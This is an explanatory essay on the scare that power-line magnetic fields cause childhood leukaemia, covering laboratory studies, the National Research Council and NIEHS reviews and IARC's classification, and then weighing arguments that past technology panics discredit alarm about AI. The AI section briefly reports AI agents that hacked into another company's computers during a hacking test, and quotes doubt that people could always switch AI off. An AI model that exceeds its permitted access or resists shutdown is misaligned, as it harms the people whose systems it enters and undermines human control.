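A carcinogen need not break DNA. Researchers distinguish initiators, which damage DNA and start a cancer, from promoters, which help a cancer develop once something else has started it. Magnetic fields might act as promoters. They might also lower the body's output of melatonin, a hormone that slows the growth of some tumours. These possibilities are the best reply to the point about chemical bonds, and laboratories spent years testing them.

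Researchers tested the idea directly by keeping animals in strong fields and counting their tumours. The National Research Council's committee found no convincing evidence that 60-cycle fields alone cause cancer in animals, but some evidence that they promote tumours started by another agent. In Germany, Wolfgang Löscher gave rats a chemical carcinogen and then kept 99 of them in a 100 µT field for three months. Microwave News (1993) reported that the share of these rats that developed tumours was 50% higher than among rats given only the chemical.

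The German experiments found what would be expected of a tumour promoter, but they used a field 250 times the 0.4 µT at which the pooled studies of children found an excess. The National Research Council's committee noted that the tumours in experiments of this kind did not follow the usual relationship between dose and effect, and that nobody had yet replicated the findings. Jerry Williams, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins who sat on the committee, later called the experiments "fundamentally flawed".

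Cells in culture respond to strong fields. Above about 50 µT, researchers found changes in calcium levels and gene activity, and doctors use much stronger pulsed fields to help broken bones heal. But the committee found no reproducible damage to genetic material at any strength, and no independently replicated effect on cells at the strengths usual in homes. In 1998 a panel assembled by the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) reached a similar view, judging the evidence for plausible toxic effects on cells to be moderate above 100 µT and weak below, according to Microwave News' *NIEHS Panel Finds EMFs Are "Possible" Human Carcinogens* (1998).

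The best candidate for an effect at lower strengths involved melatonin. Human breast cancer cells that the hormone had stopped from growing began to grow again in a field of 1.2 µT, but not at 0.2 µT. By 1998 four laboratories had reported this, which was unusual because results in this area of research often failed to repeat. However, it happened in only one subtype of breast cancer cell, and one sceptical researcher thought the change was within the experiment's normal variability. Most animal studies suggested that fields of 10 µT or more might lower melatonin at night, but no one had linked this drop to any harm, and studies of people were inconclusive.

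Paul Gailey, a member of the NIEHS panel, objected that laboratories used smooth, regular fields, while the fields in a home are full of spikes and irregularities. He compared this to judging whether water is safe to drink by testing for two out of dozens of contaminants. This is a fair criticism of the negative experiments, and it also means that nobody knew which feature of the field to look for.

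### From "promotion" to "probable"

The Office of Technology Assessment published the first of the major American reviews in 1989. The review stated that experiments "clearly establish" that low-frequency magnetic fields can change biological systems. It identified cancer promotion as the possible effect that most warranted public health concern, but found no basis for asserting a significant risk.

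The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in the draft that leaked in 1990. According to Microwave News, the draft called the fields "probable human carcinogens", but the agency removed the phrase before releasing the document. Slesin blames Bromley, the White House science adviser and a friend and Yale colleague of Adair's, for the removal. Microwave News (1990) reported that the Air Force also attacked the draft.

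Part of the quarrel was about the label "probable". Under the EPA's own guidelines, limited evidence from studies of people was normally enough for that label, but under IARC's rules it normally justified only "possible" unless there was also strong evidence from animals. To a newspaper reader, "probable" meant that the fields more likely than not cause cancer, which the draft's evidence did not support. In 1993 the EPA decided to write a 30-page summary of the science instead of revising the draft.

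Bennett contributed to a 1992 review for the White House by Oak Ridge Associated Universities, which found much alarm about the subject but little meaningful research. In April 1995 the council of the American Physical Society declared that the conjectures linking cancer to power-line fields "have not been scientifically substantiated". Both statements appear in the American Institute of Physics' *Research Council Panel Tries to End Controversy Linking EMFs with Cancer* (1997).

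### The National Research Council report

The most thorough American review began when voters in Pennsylvania asked their congressman, Joseph McDade, whether the fields were dangerous. In 1991 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out. The academy's operating arm, the National Research Council, appointed a committee of 16 to review the evidence on cancer, on reproduction and development, and on learning and behaviour. The committee was to focus on exposures in the home and to estimate the size of the risk if the data allowed.

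Charles Stevens of the Salk Institute, who chaired the panel and was new to the subject, wrote in the National Research Council volume that some members had started out believing that household fields had been shown to cause disease, while others doubted it. The vice-chair was David Savitz, whose Denver study had done much to spread the concern, and Daniel Wartenberg was also a member. The panel worked for nearly three years and reviewed more than 500 studies. All 16 members signed its findings, which it released on 31 October 1996, although the published book is dated 1997.

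The National Research Council's *Possible Health Effects of Exposure to Residential Electric and Magnetic Fields* concluded that the evidence "does not show that exposure to these fields presents a human-health hazard". Yet it accepted that leukaemia was more common in homes with high wire codes. This excess was statistically significant and remained when any single study was left out.

The committee answered by pointing to the wire-code paradox. Leukaemia was associated with the wiring outside homes but not with the magnetic fields measured inside them, so something else about those streets might be responsible. The committee did not know what this was and wanted further research to identify it, even if it turned out to have nothing to do with magnetic fields.

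The argument was reasonable in 1996, but the pooled analysis of 2000 undercut its main support by finding the opposite pattern, an excess in strong fields but no clear link with wire codes. The committee's broader verdict was less affected because it also rested on the lack of a known mechanism and on weak results from cell and animal studies.

The committee declined to calculate a risk. A formal risk assessment identifies a hazard, works out how harm increases with dose, estimates people's exposure and combines these into a number. The first two steps failed here. Some members thought the data too inconclusive to attempt a calculation. Others thought one was possible but expected the public to misread the result.

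Headlines such as "Panel Finds EMFs Pose No Threat" overstated the committee's conclusion. Three of its members publicly warned that the question could not be ignored just because proof was lacking, as the physicist David Hafemeister recounted in Physics and Society's *Reviews* (1997). Wartenberg and another member, Richard Luben, wrote to The New York Times that the excess of leukaemia was valid and that the real debate was whether the fields or some other factor explained it. Their letter was consistent with the report they had signed and emphasised the part that the headlines left out.

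### The missing workers

Slesin's more specific complaint was that the committee ignored studies of people who work with electricity. In 1982 the epidemiologist Samuel Milham had pointed out that electrical workers had higher rates of leukaemia, and many more papers followed. These studies mattered because workers' exposures are often much higher than those at home. When someone asked why the report left the studies out, a panel member answered that they were not relevant to the assignment.

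The complaint is partly right. The National Research Council's chapter on risk describes a "moderately consistent, statistically significant association" between jobs with high exposure and both leukaemia and brain cancer. It calls the association unexplained. But the committee's main conclusion covers only fields in the home, and the summary does not mention the association with work. Hafemeister, a firm sceptic who had reviewed the evidence for the American Physical Society, also regretted that the committee drew no conclusion about workers. He thought the data on workers clearly failed to support a link with cancer.

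The 1998 NIEHS panel did consider data on workers, which supported Slesin's case only a little. The panel voted 14 to 11 that there was limited evidence of a link with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a disease of adults. An overwhelming majority found the evidence inadequate for acute myeloid leukaemia, brain tumours and breast cancer in workers.

### Nineteen votes to nine

NIEHS had assembled that panel as part of the federal research programme of 1992, known as EMF-RAPID. Its 30 members met near Minneapolis for ten days and followed IARC's procedures. On 24 June 1998 they voted 19 to 9, with one abstention, to class the fields as "possible" human carcinogens. (Slesin was a member, so Microwave News was reporting on a vote in which its own editor took part.)

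The panel based its decision on studies of people. It voted 22 to 4 that there was limited evidence associating household magnetic fields with childhood leukaemia. Nobody argued that the animal experiments supported a cancer risk. Most of the animal specialists wanted to say that those experiments suggested there was no risk, but the full panel overruled them, 19 to 8, and called the animal evidence inadequate.

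The chair, Michael Gallo, told the press that the risk was "probably quite small". The official who organised the meeting admitted that in ten days nobody had discussed how large the risk was. Gallo may well have been right, but he could not have known it from the vote, which was about the strength of the evidence.

The institute's director reported to Congress in 1999 that the evidence of any health risk was weak, but enough that he could not call the fields entirely safe. He recommended informing the public rather than imposing strict regulation. The National Research Council reviewed the whole programme that year and was more dismissive. It found no support for the idea that electricity posed a major unrecognised danger and advised against another special research programme.

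### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

In 2001, a panel of 20 experts unanimously put power-frequency magnetic fields in IARC's Group 2B. An agent usually enters this group when there is limited evidence in people and less than sufficient evidence in animals. IARC calls evidence in people "limited" when, as in the leukaemia studies, researchers have seen an association and a causal explanation is credible, but they cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence.

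In 1998 Group 2B contained 225 agents, including lead, saccharin and the insecticide DDT. IARC has since moved saccharin down to Group 3, for agents it cannot classify, and DDT up to "probably carcinogenic". A 2B listing is therefore a poor guide to whether later evidence will strengthen or weaken the case that an agent causes cancer.

The 1996 committee asked whether the evidence was conclusive and consistent enough to show a hazard, while the IARC panel asked whether it was good enough to keep a hazard under consideration. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the fields cause leukaemia could honestly answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Several scientists came close to doing that. Of the four people who served on both the National Research Council committee and the NIEHS panel, three voted for "possible" and one, Williams, voted against.

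Later reviews have stayed between the two positions. In 2007 the World Health Organization judged the evidence on childhood leukaemia too weak to establish a cause but strong enough to remain a concern. It supported very cheap ways of reducing exposure and opposed arbitrarily low limits. In 2015 the European Commission's scientific committee on emerging health risks acknowledged the association above 0.3 to 0.4 µT, but said that the lack of a mechanism or experimental support and the flaws in the studies prevented a causal interpretation. IARC has not changed its classification.

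### Why nobody can prove zero risk

No amount of research could have justified declaring the fields safe, as some people wanted the panels to do. Suppose researchers expose 100 mice to a field and none develops leukaemia. The true risk could still be 3%, because at that risk a group of 100 mice would have no cases about one time in twenty. To rule out a risk of 1 in 20,000, roughly an American child's yearly risk of leukaemia, the researchers would need about 60,000 mice with no cases. Even then, they would have tested only one strain of mouse in one kind of field.

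The 1996 committee said more generally that no study can prove an agent harmless at every dose, in every combination with other agents and for the most sensitive people. IARC's lists reflect this. Of the 834 agents it had classified by 1998, only one, a chemical used to make nylon, was in the group for agents that are probably not carcinogenic.

Research can, however, put an upper limit on a risk. Wilson Quarterly's *Electromagnetism Unplugged* summarises the argument of Jon Palfreman, who made the Frontline documentary, that a link so hard to prove cannot be large. This holds only if the studies measured exposure reasonably well, since bad measurements can hide a substantial risk. If they did, the combined results of the three pooled analyses are hard to reconcile with much more than a doubling of leukaemia risk at exposures above 0.4 µT.

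## How past technology panics are used to argue against alarm about AI

Writers who think fears about artificial intelligence are exaggerated often point to older fears that came to nothing, but seldom, if ever, to the fear of power lines. Searches have found no published essay that cites the power-line scare as a reason to discount warnings about AI. The nearest match is a public list of "fake catastrophes" by the blogger Andy Masley, which includes the belief that mobile phones, 5G and wifi cause cancer. Those technologies use radio waves, not power-frequency fields, and the list is about false catastrophes in general. *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity* (Jones, 2024), published in Fortune, compares AI with the electrification of the 1880s, but the power-line danger it discusses is electrocution, not cancer.

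A similar fear has arisen about data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Kenney (2026), in *What Kind Of Radiation Do Data Centers Emit?*, assured readers of a technology site that the radiation is not a dangerous type and stays close to its source. A Kentucky farmer who refused $26 million for her land told CNN that data centres vibrate at a low frequency that can raise cortisol, a stress hormone. The columnist Jonah Goldberg cites her in The Fulcrum's *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers* (2026). Research on power lines is direct evidence about the magnetic fields of a data centre's cables, because they are the same kind of field. The scare can serve only as an analogy for the fear that AI systems will escape human control or kill people.

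### The class to which the scare belongs

These writers invoke waves of public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of harm, which they call technology panics, technopanics or moral panics. The power-line scare belongs to this category, though they do not name it.

Some of the lists of past panics consist of fears about culture and morals. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) covers printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and runaway boys, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Goldberg adds comic books and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

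Other lists consist of predicted catastrophes. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recalls that a magazine announced in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), quotes the eminent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. The historian Victor Davis Hanson, in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026), lists overpopulation, nuclear winter and climate change. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, notes that newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might become "the monster in control".

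The power-line scare does not fit neatly into either kind of list, because it concerned a physical illness that scientists could look for, and nobody thought it would end civilisation.

### The base-rate argument

Lewis gives the simplest version of the argument in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, where he calls AI only the newest of many panics and writes that all of them "have proven to be wrong". Step by step, it runs:

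1. Most past alarms about technology were false.
2. The alarm about AI belongs to the same class.
3. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably false.

Invented numbers show how much this establishes. Suppose that 10% of new technologies are seriously hazardous, and that people raise an alarm about 90% of the hazardous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 are hazardous and 90 of these cause alarm. The other 900 are harmless, and 270 of them cause alarm. The chance that a technology is hazardous (*H*), given an alarm (*A*), is

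P(*H* | *A*) = 90 / (90 + 270) = 25%.

The conclusion holds because three alarms in four are false. But an alarm also raises the probability that a technology is hazardous from 10% to 25%. For a technology that nobody worried about, the probability would be 10 in 640, or 1.6%.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and that people raise an alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. There would be 90 true alarms and 810 false ones, so the chance of a hazard after an alarm would be 10%, the same as before it. Frequent false alarms can therefore make an alarm worthless as evidence, but an alarm would be evidence of safety only if people raised alarms more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and nobody has shown that they do.

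The record of false alarms is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook, in *AI Is Becoming More Like People*, names ten predicted dooms, from machine guns to resource exhaustion, and writes that "All doomsday predictions proved wrong." Even if 26% of such predictions were true, ten in a row would turn out false about one time in twenty. By the same arithmetic, a 3% risk remains possible after 100 mice have stayed healthy. A run of 30 false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and Mueller presents a 10% chance of extinction within a decade as extravagant. Easterbrook himself adds that the record does not ensure such predictions will always be wrong.

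The failure of every past prediction of human extinction does not show whether people were safe or lucky, because nobody would be alive to record one that had come true. Predictions of lesser catastrophes are a better guide because people survive to record the ones that come true, but that record contains true alarms as well as false ones.

### The argument from a shared pattern

Other sceptics rely more on how closely alarm about AI resembles past panics than on how many such panics there have been. Grady and Castro describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages. At first only specialists know the technology, and fear is low. Then campaigners, politicians and the press spread alarm until only the most outrageous claims get attention. Fear declines as the public starts to use the technology, and finally the alarmists move on to something newer. In 2023 they placed generative AI, which produces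 text, images and video on request, in the stage of rising panic.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, look for signs of panic in writing about AI, such as talk of end times, allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. Their examples include a 2023 cover of *Time* that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". They also quote an essay in that magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

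The power-line scare supplies four features for an argument of this kind. Its signals were weak, since the association depended on a few dozen highly exposed children. The reporting was vivid. In the broadcasts collected in Retro Report's *Power Line Fears*, ABC's Nightline relayed Brodeur's claim that the fields were turning "millions of human beings into test animals", and CBS warned of "a danger close to home". There was a story of concealment, which Brodeur put into the subtitle of his 1993 book: Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* gives it in full, including the words "Trying to Hide the Cancer Hazard". And people demanded proof of safety. The radiation biologist John Moulder could only answer that "we cannot prove that the risk is zero", as The Week's *Retro Report looks at America's persistent panic over power lines and cancer* reports. The argument then runs:

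1. False alarms have combined weak signals, vivid reporting, a story of concealment and a demand to prove safety.
2. The alarm about AI combines them too.
3. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably false.

This argument works only if true alarms usually lack those features. Brodeur's asbestos reporting was also vivid and alleged concealment, and he was right about the danger to workers. Of the four features, only the weakness of the signals helps much in judging whether a hazard exists. The others describe how frightened people behave, and people get frightened of real dangers too. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues acknowledge that the label "technopanic" does not mean the technology is harmless.

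A related problem with the four-stage cycle is that nobody can tell during the second stage whether the third will follow. The cycle also fits power lines badly. Household electricity was generations old when the fear began, so the public did not calm down by getting used to a new technology. The scare faded around the time a large American study and a national review were published.

Grady and Castro's own history shows that an exaggerated alarm can contain a fair complaint. The composer John Philip Sousa wrote in 1906 that recorded music would stop people learning to sing and would spoil romance. He also objected that companies were copying composers' work by the thousand, which Grady and Castro call a legitimate issue. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records, and it lifted the ban only in return for royalties.

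The second premise is also doubtful, because the idea of concealment fits AI poorly. Hanson observes that the AI company Anthropic itself publicised the cybersecurity risks of its most advanced models.

### Power lines and AI compared

Many of the warnings about AI come from people who build it, whereas the alarm about power lines came from outsiders and the industry denied it. In *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*, a column hostile to the alarm, Josh Hammer (2026) finds it unusual that industry leaders should "fan the flames of a moral panic ignited by their own product". Hanson's account of September 2026 includes Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and who resigned and publicly warned that AI threatened the world.

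Such warnings deserve more weight if insiders rarely raise alarms about harmless products. Suppose insiders would warn about 60 of the 100 hazardous technologies in the earlier example, but only 45 (5%) of the 900 harmless ones. Then 60 of their 105 warnings, or 57%, would be true.

Sceptics answer that AI companies gain from frightening people, so their false-alarm rate must be much higher than 5%. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. Hanson doubts that the executives are sincere, because Anthropic had just built an automated biology laboratory even though AI-made plagues are a standard part of the doomsday case. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues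 that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

These are good reasons to discount an executive's warning, but they do not explain why someone would give up a job to deliver one. Ball's point would also count against the industry's promises of great benefits. Similar suspicions circulated during the power-line scare, but they did not help anyone find out whether the fields caused leukaemia. Bennett called the study of the fields a "new growth industry", and Brodeur distrusted scientists who took the utilities' money.

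A bigger difference is that people have observed specific incidents involving AI. The evidence against power lines was a small statistical excess of illness among children, and nobody could identify a particular child whom a power line had made ill. AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 that included one in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, hacked into another company's computers. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the hack on negligence by a company in a hurry to do well on a hacking test. He compares it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest.

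Newport may be right about the company, but the harm still happened, and the agents caused it. In the power-line scare, people did have cancer, but it was unclear whether power lines had caused it. The uncertainty about AI is whether break-ins will lead to a catastrophe, which no number of break-ins can establish by itself.

Sceptics of the power-line scare could point out that the electric field household magnetic fields induce in a cell is far weaker than the cell's own thermal noise. Sceptics of AI alarm have no such argument from physics, because nobody has a similar calculation for what a more capable AI system could do. Easterbrook, who expects AI to be mostly beneficial, still thinks it brings a new kind of risk, "a technology that can make its own decisions", and doubts that people could always switch it off.

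However, the lack of a limit is not evidence of danger. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus (2025) makes the narrower criticism that their case depends on unsettled questions. If so, the certainty in the book's title is unjustified, and so is Lewis's certainty that the fear is "nonsense with no basis in fact".

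The feared harms also differ greatly in size. If magnetic fields cause leukaemia, they would account for less than 1% of childhood cases in the pooled studies. The worst fear about AI is human extinction. Most of the past fears that sceptics list involved far smaller harms, and fears on the scale of extinction are mostly recent. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) found no fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin, watching the first balloons, realised that air power would transform war and was hopeful about it. Even many false alarms about novels and jazz are therefore weak evidence of how often predictions of extinction are wrong.

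The size of a harm does not make it more likely, and a vague forecast of an enormous harm is hard to test. Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave extinction a 10% chance can say they were "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would not refute a single 10% forecast. But forecasters who make many predictions can be checked. If someone gives each of 50 unrelated events a 10% chance, and those forecasts are accurate, the chance that none of the events happens is only about 1 in 200.

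Researchers had time to study power lines. Twenty-one years passed between the first Denver study and the pooled analyses of 2000, and the fields did not change in the meantime. If the worst fears had proved right, utilities could still have reduced the fields, though too late for the children who had already fallen ill. Grady and Castro recommend similar patience with AI, asking lawmakers to delay rules aimed at generative AI until the hysteria dissipates. Waiting is sensible when harms appear gradually and people can undo them, but risky when a harm is sudden or permanent. AI also changes so fast that a study of one system may be out of date when it appears, and a rule written for one generation of systems may not suit the next.

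### Alarms that proved right

Anyone who compiles a list of panics is likely to start from alarms already known to be false. In the first invented example, 90 of the 360 alarms were true, but a writer who listed only the other 270 could report that every past alarm had been false.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has catalogued some cases that such lists leave out. Scientists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases, would destroy atmospheric ozone. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and measurements from aircraft showed that the loss was widespread. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased the gases out. Another example is mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed in Britain. Ministers told the public that beef was safe, and people later died of the human form of the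 disease.

A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. Easterbrook counts acid rain among the failed predictions of doom, but Hanson calls the original concern legitimate, and governments reduced acid rain by cutting the emissions that caused it. Lewis exempts nuclear war from his own rule, saying it "alone posed real existential threat", and credits the dismantling of warheads with reducing the danger. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." But societies seldom decide to do so until someone has raised an alarm. Including climate change in Hanson's list is a clearer mistake, because the planet has kept warming much as climate scientists projected.

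Sceptics can fairly reply that none of the true alarms was about extinction, and that measurements eventually confirmed the one about CFCs. The second point is more useful because it suggests asking what the people giving a warning predicted and whether anyone has since observed it. Masley's list of fake catastrophes ends with some he had expected to be fake but that turned out to be real, which is better practice than most. A proper count would have to record each alarm, who raised it, and what they predicted, all before anyone knew the outcome. No such count seems to exist, so the true values of the 90% and 30% in the example are unknown.

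### The cost of acting on a false alarm

Sceptics also argue that false alarms do damage. Goldberg writes that a moral panic killed the nuclear industry "for a generation", and a May 2026 column in Jewish World Review compares opposition to data centres with the campaign against nuclear power, whose success it calls a detriment "to this day". Lewis worries that rules based on exaggerated fear will hold back economies and hurt poorer people most. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues add that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's other risks. By one estimate, the power-line scare cost over $1 billion a year, for little or no known health benefit.

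Easterbrook's best example is in-vitro fertilisation. When Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", was born in 1978, people predicted that the technology would get out of control. She has since had two children of her own. If governments had stopped IVF because of these fears, many couples would have remained childless, and nobody could have known how many.

How much a false alarm costs depends on the remedy. If *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking on average when

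*p* × *L* > *C*.

Even an alarm that is probably false can justify a precaution. If the chance that it is true is 25%, as in the first example, a precaution is worthwhile when it costs less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent. By this test, moving a new power line away from a school might have been reasonable, even though spending $200 billion to bury old lines was not. Testing an AI system before its release is a much smaller burden than the indefinite ban that the magazine editor Michael Cuenco proposed in 2023, so much weaker evidence would justify it.

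The formula becomes unreliable when *L* is human extinction. A loss that large would seem to justify almost any precaution at almost any value of *p*, so whoever predicted the worst outcome would always win the argument. Sceptics are right to resist that. But they need an estimate of *p* too, and the only way to get a good one is to study AI systems and the people who run them.
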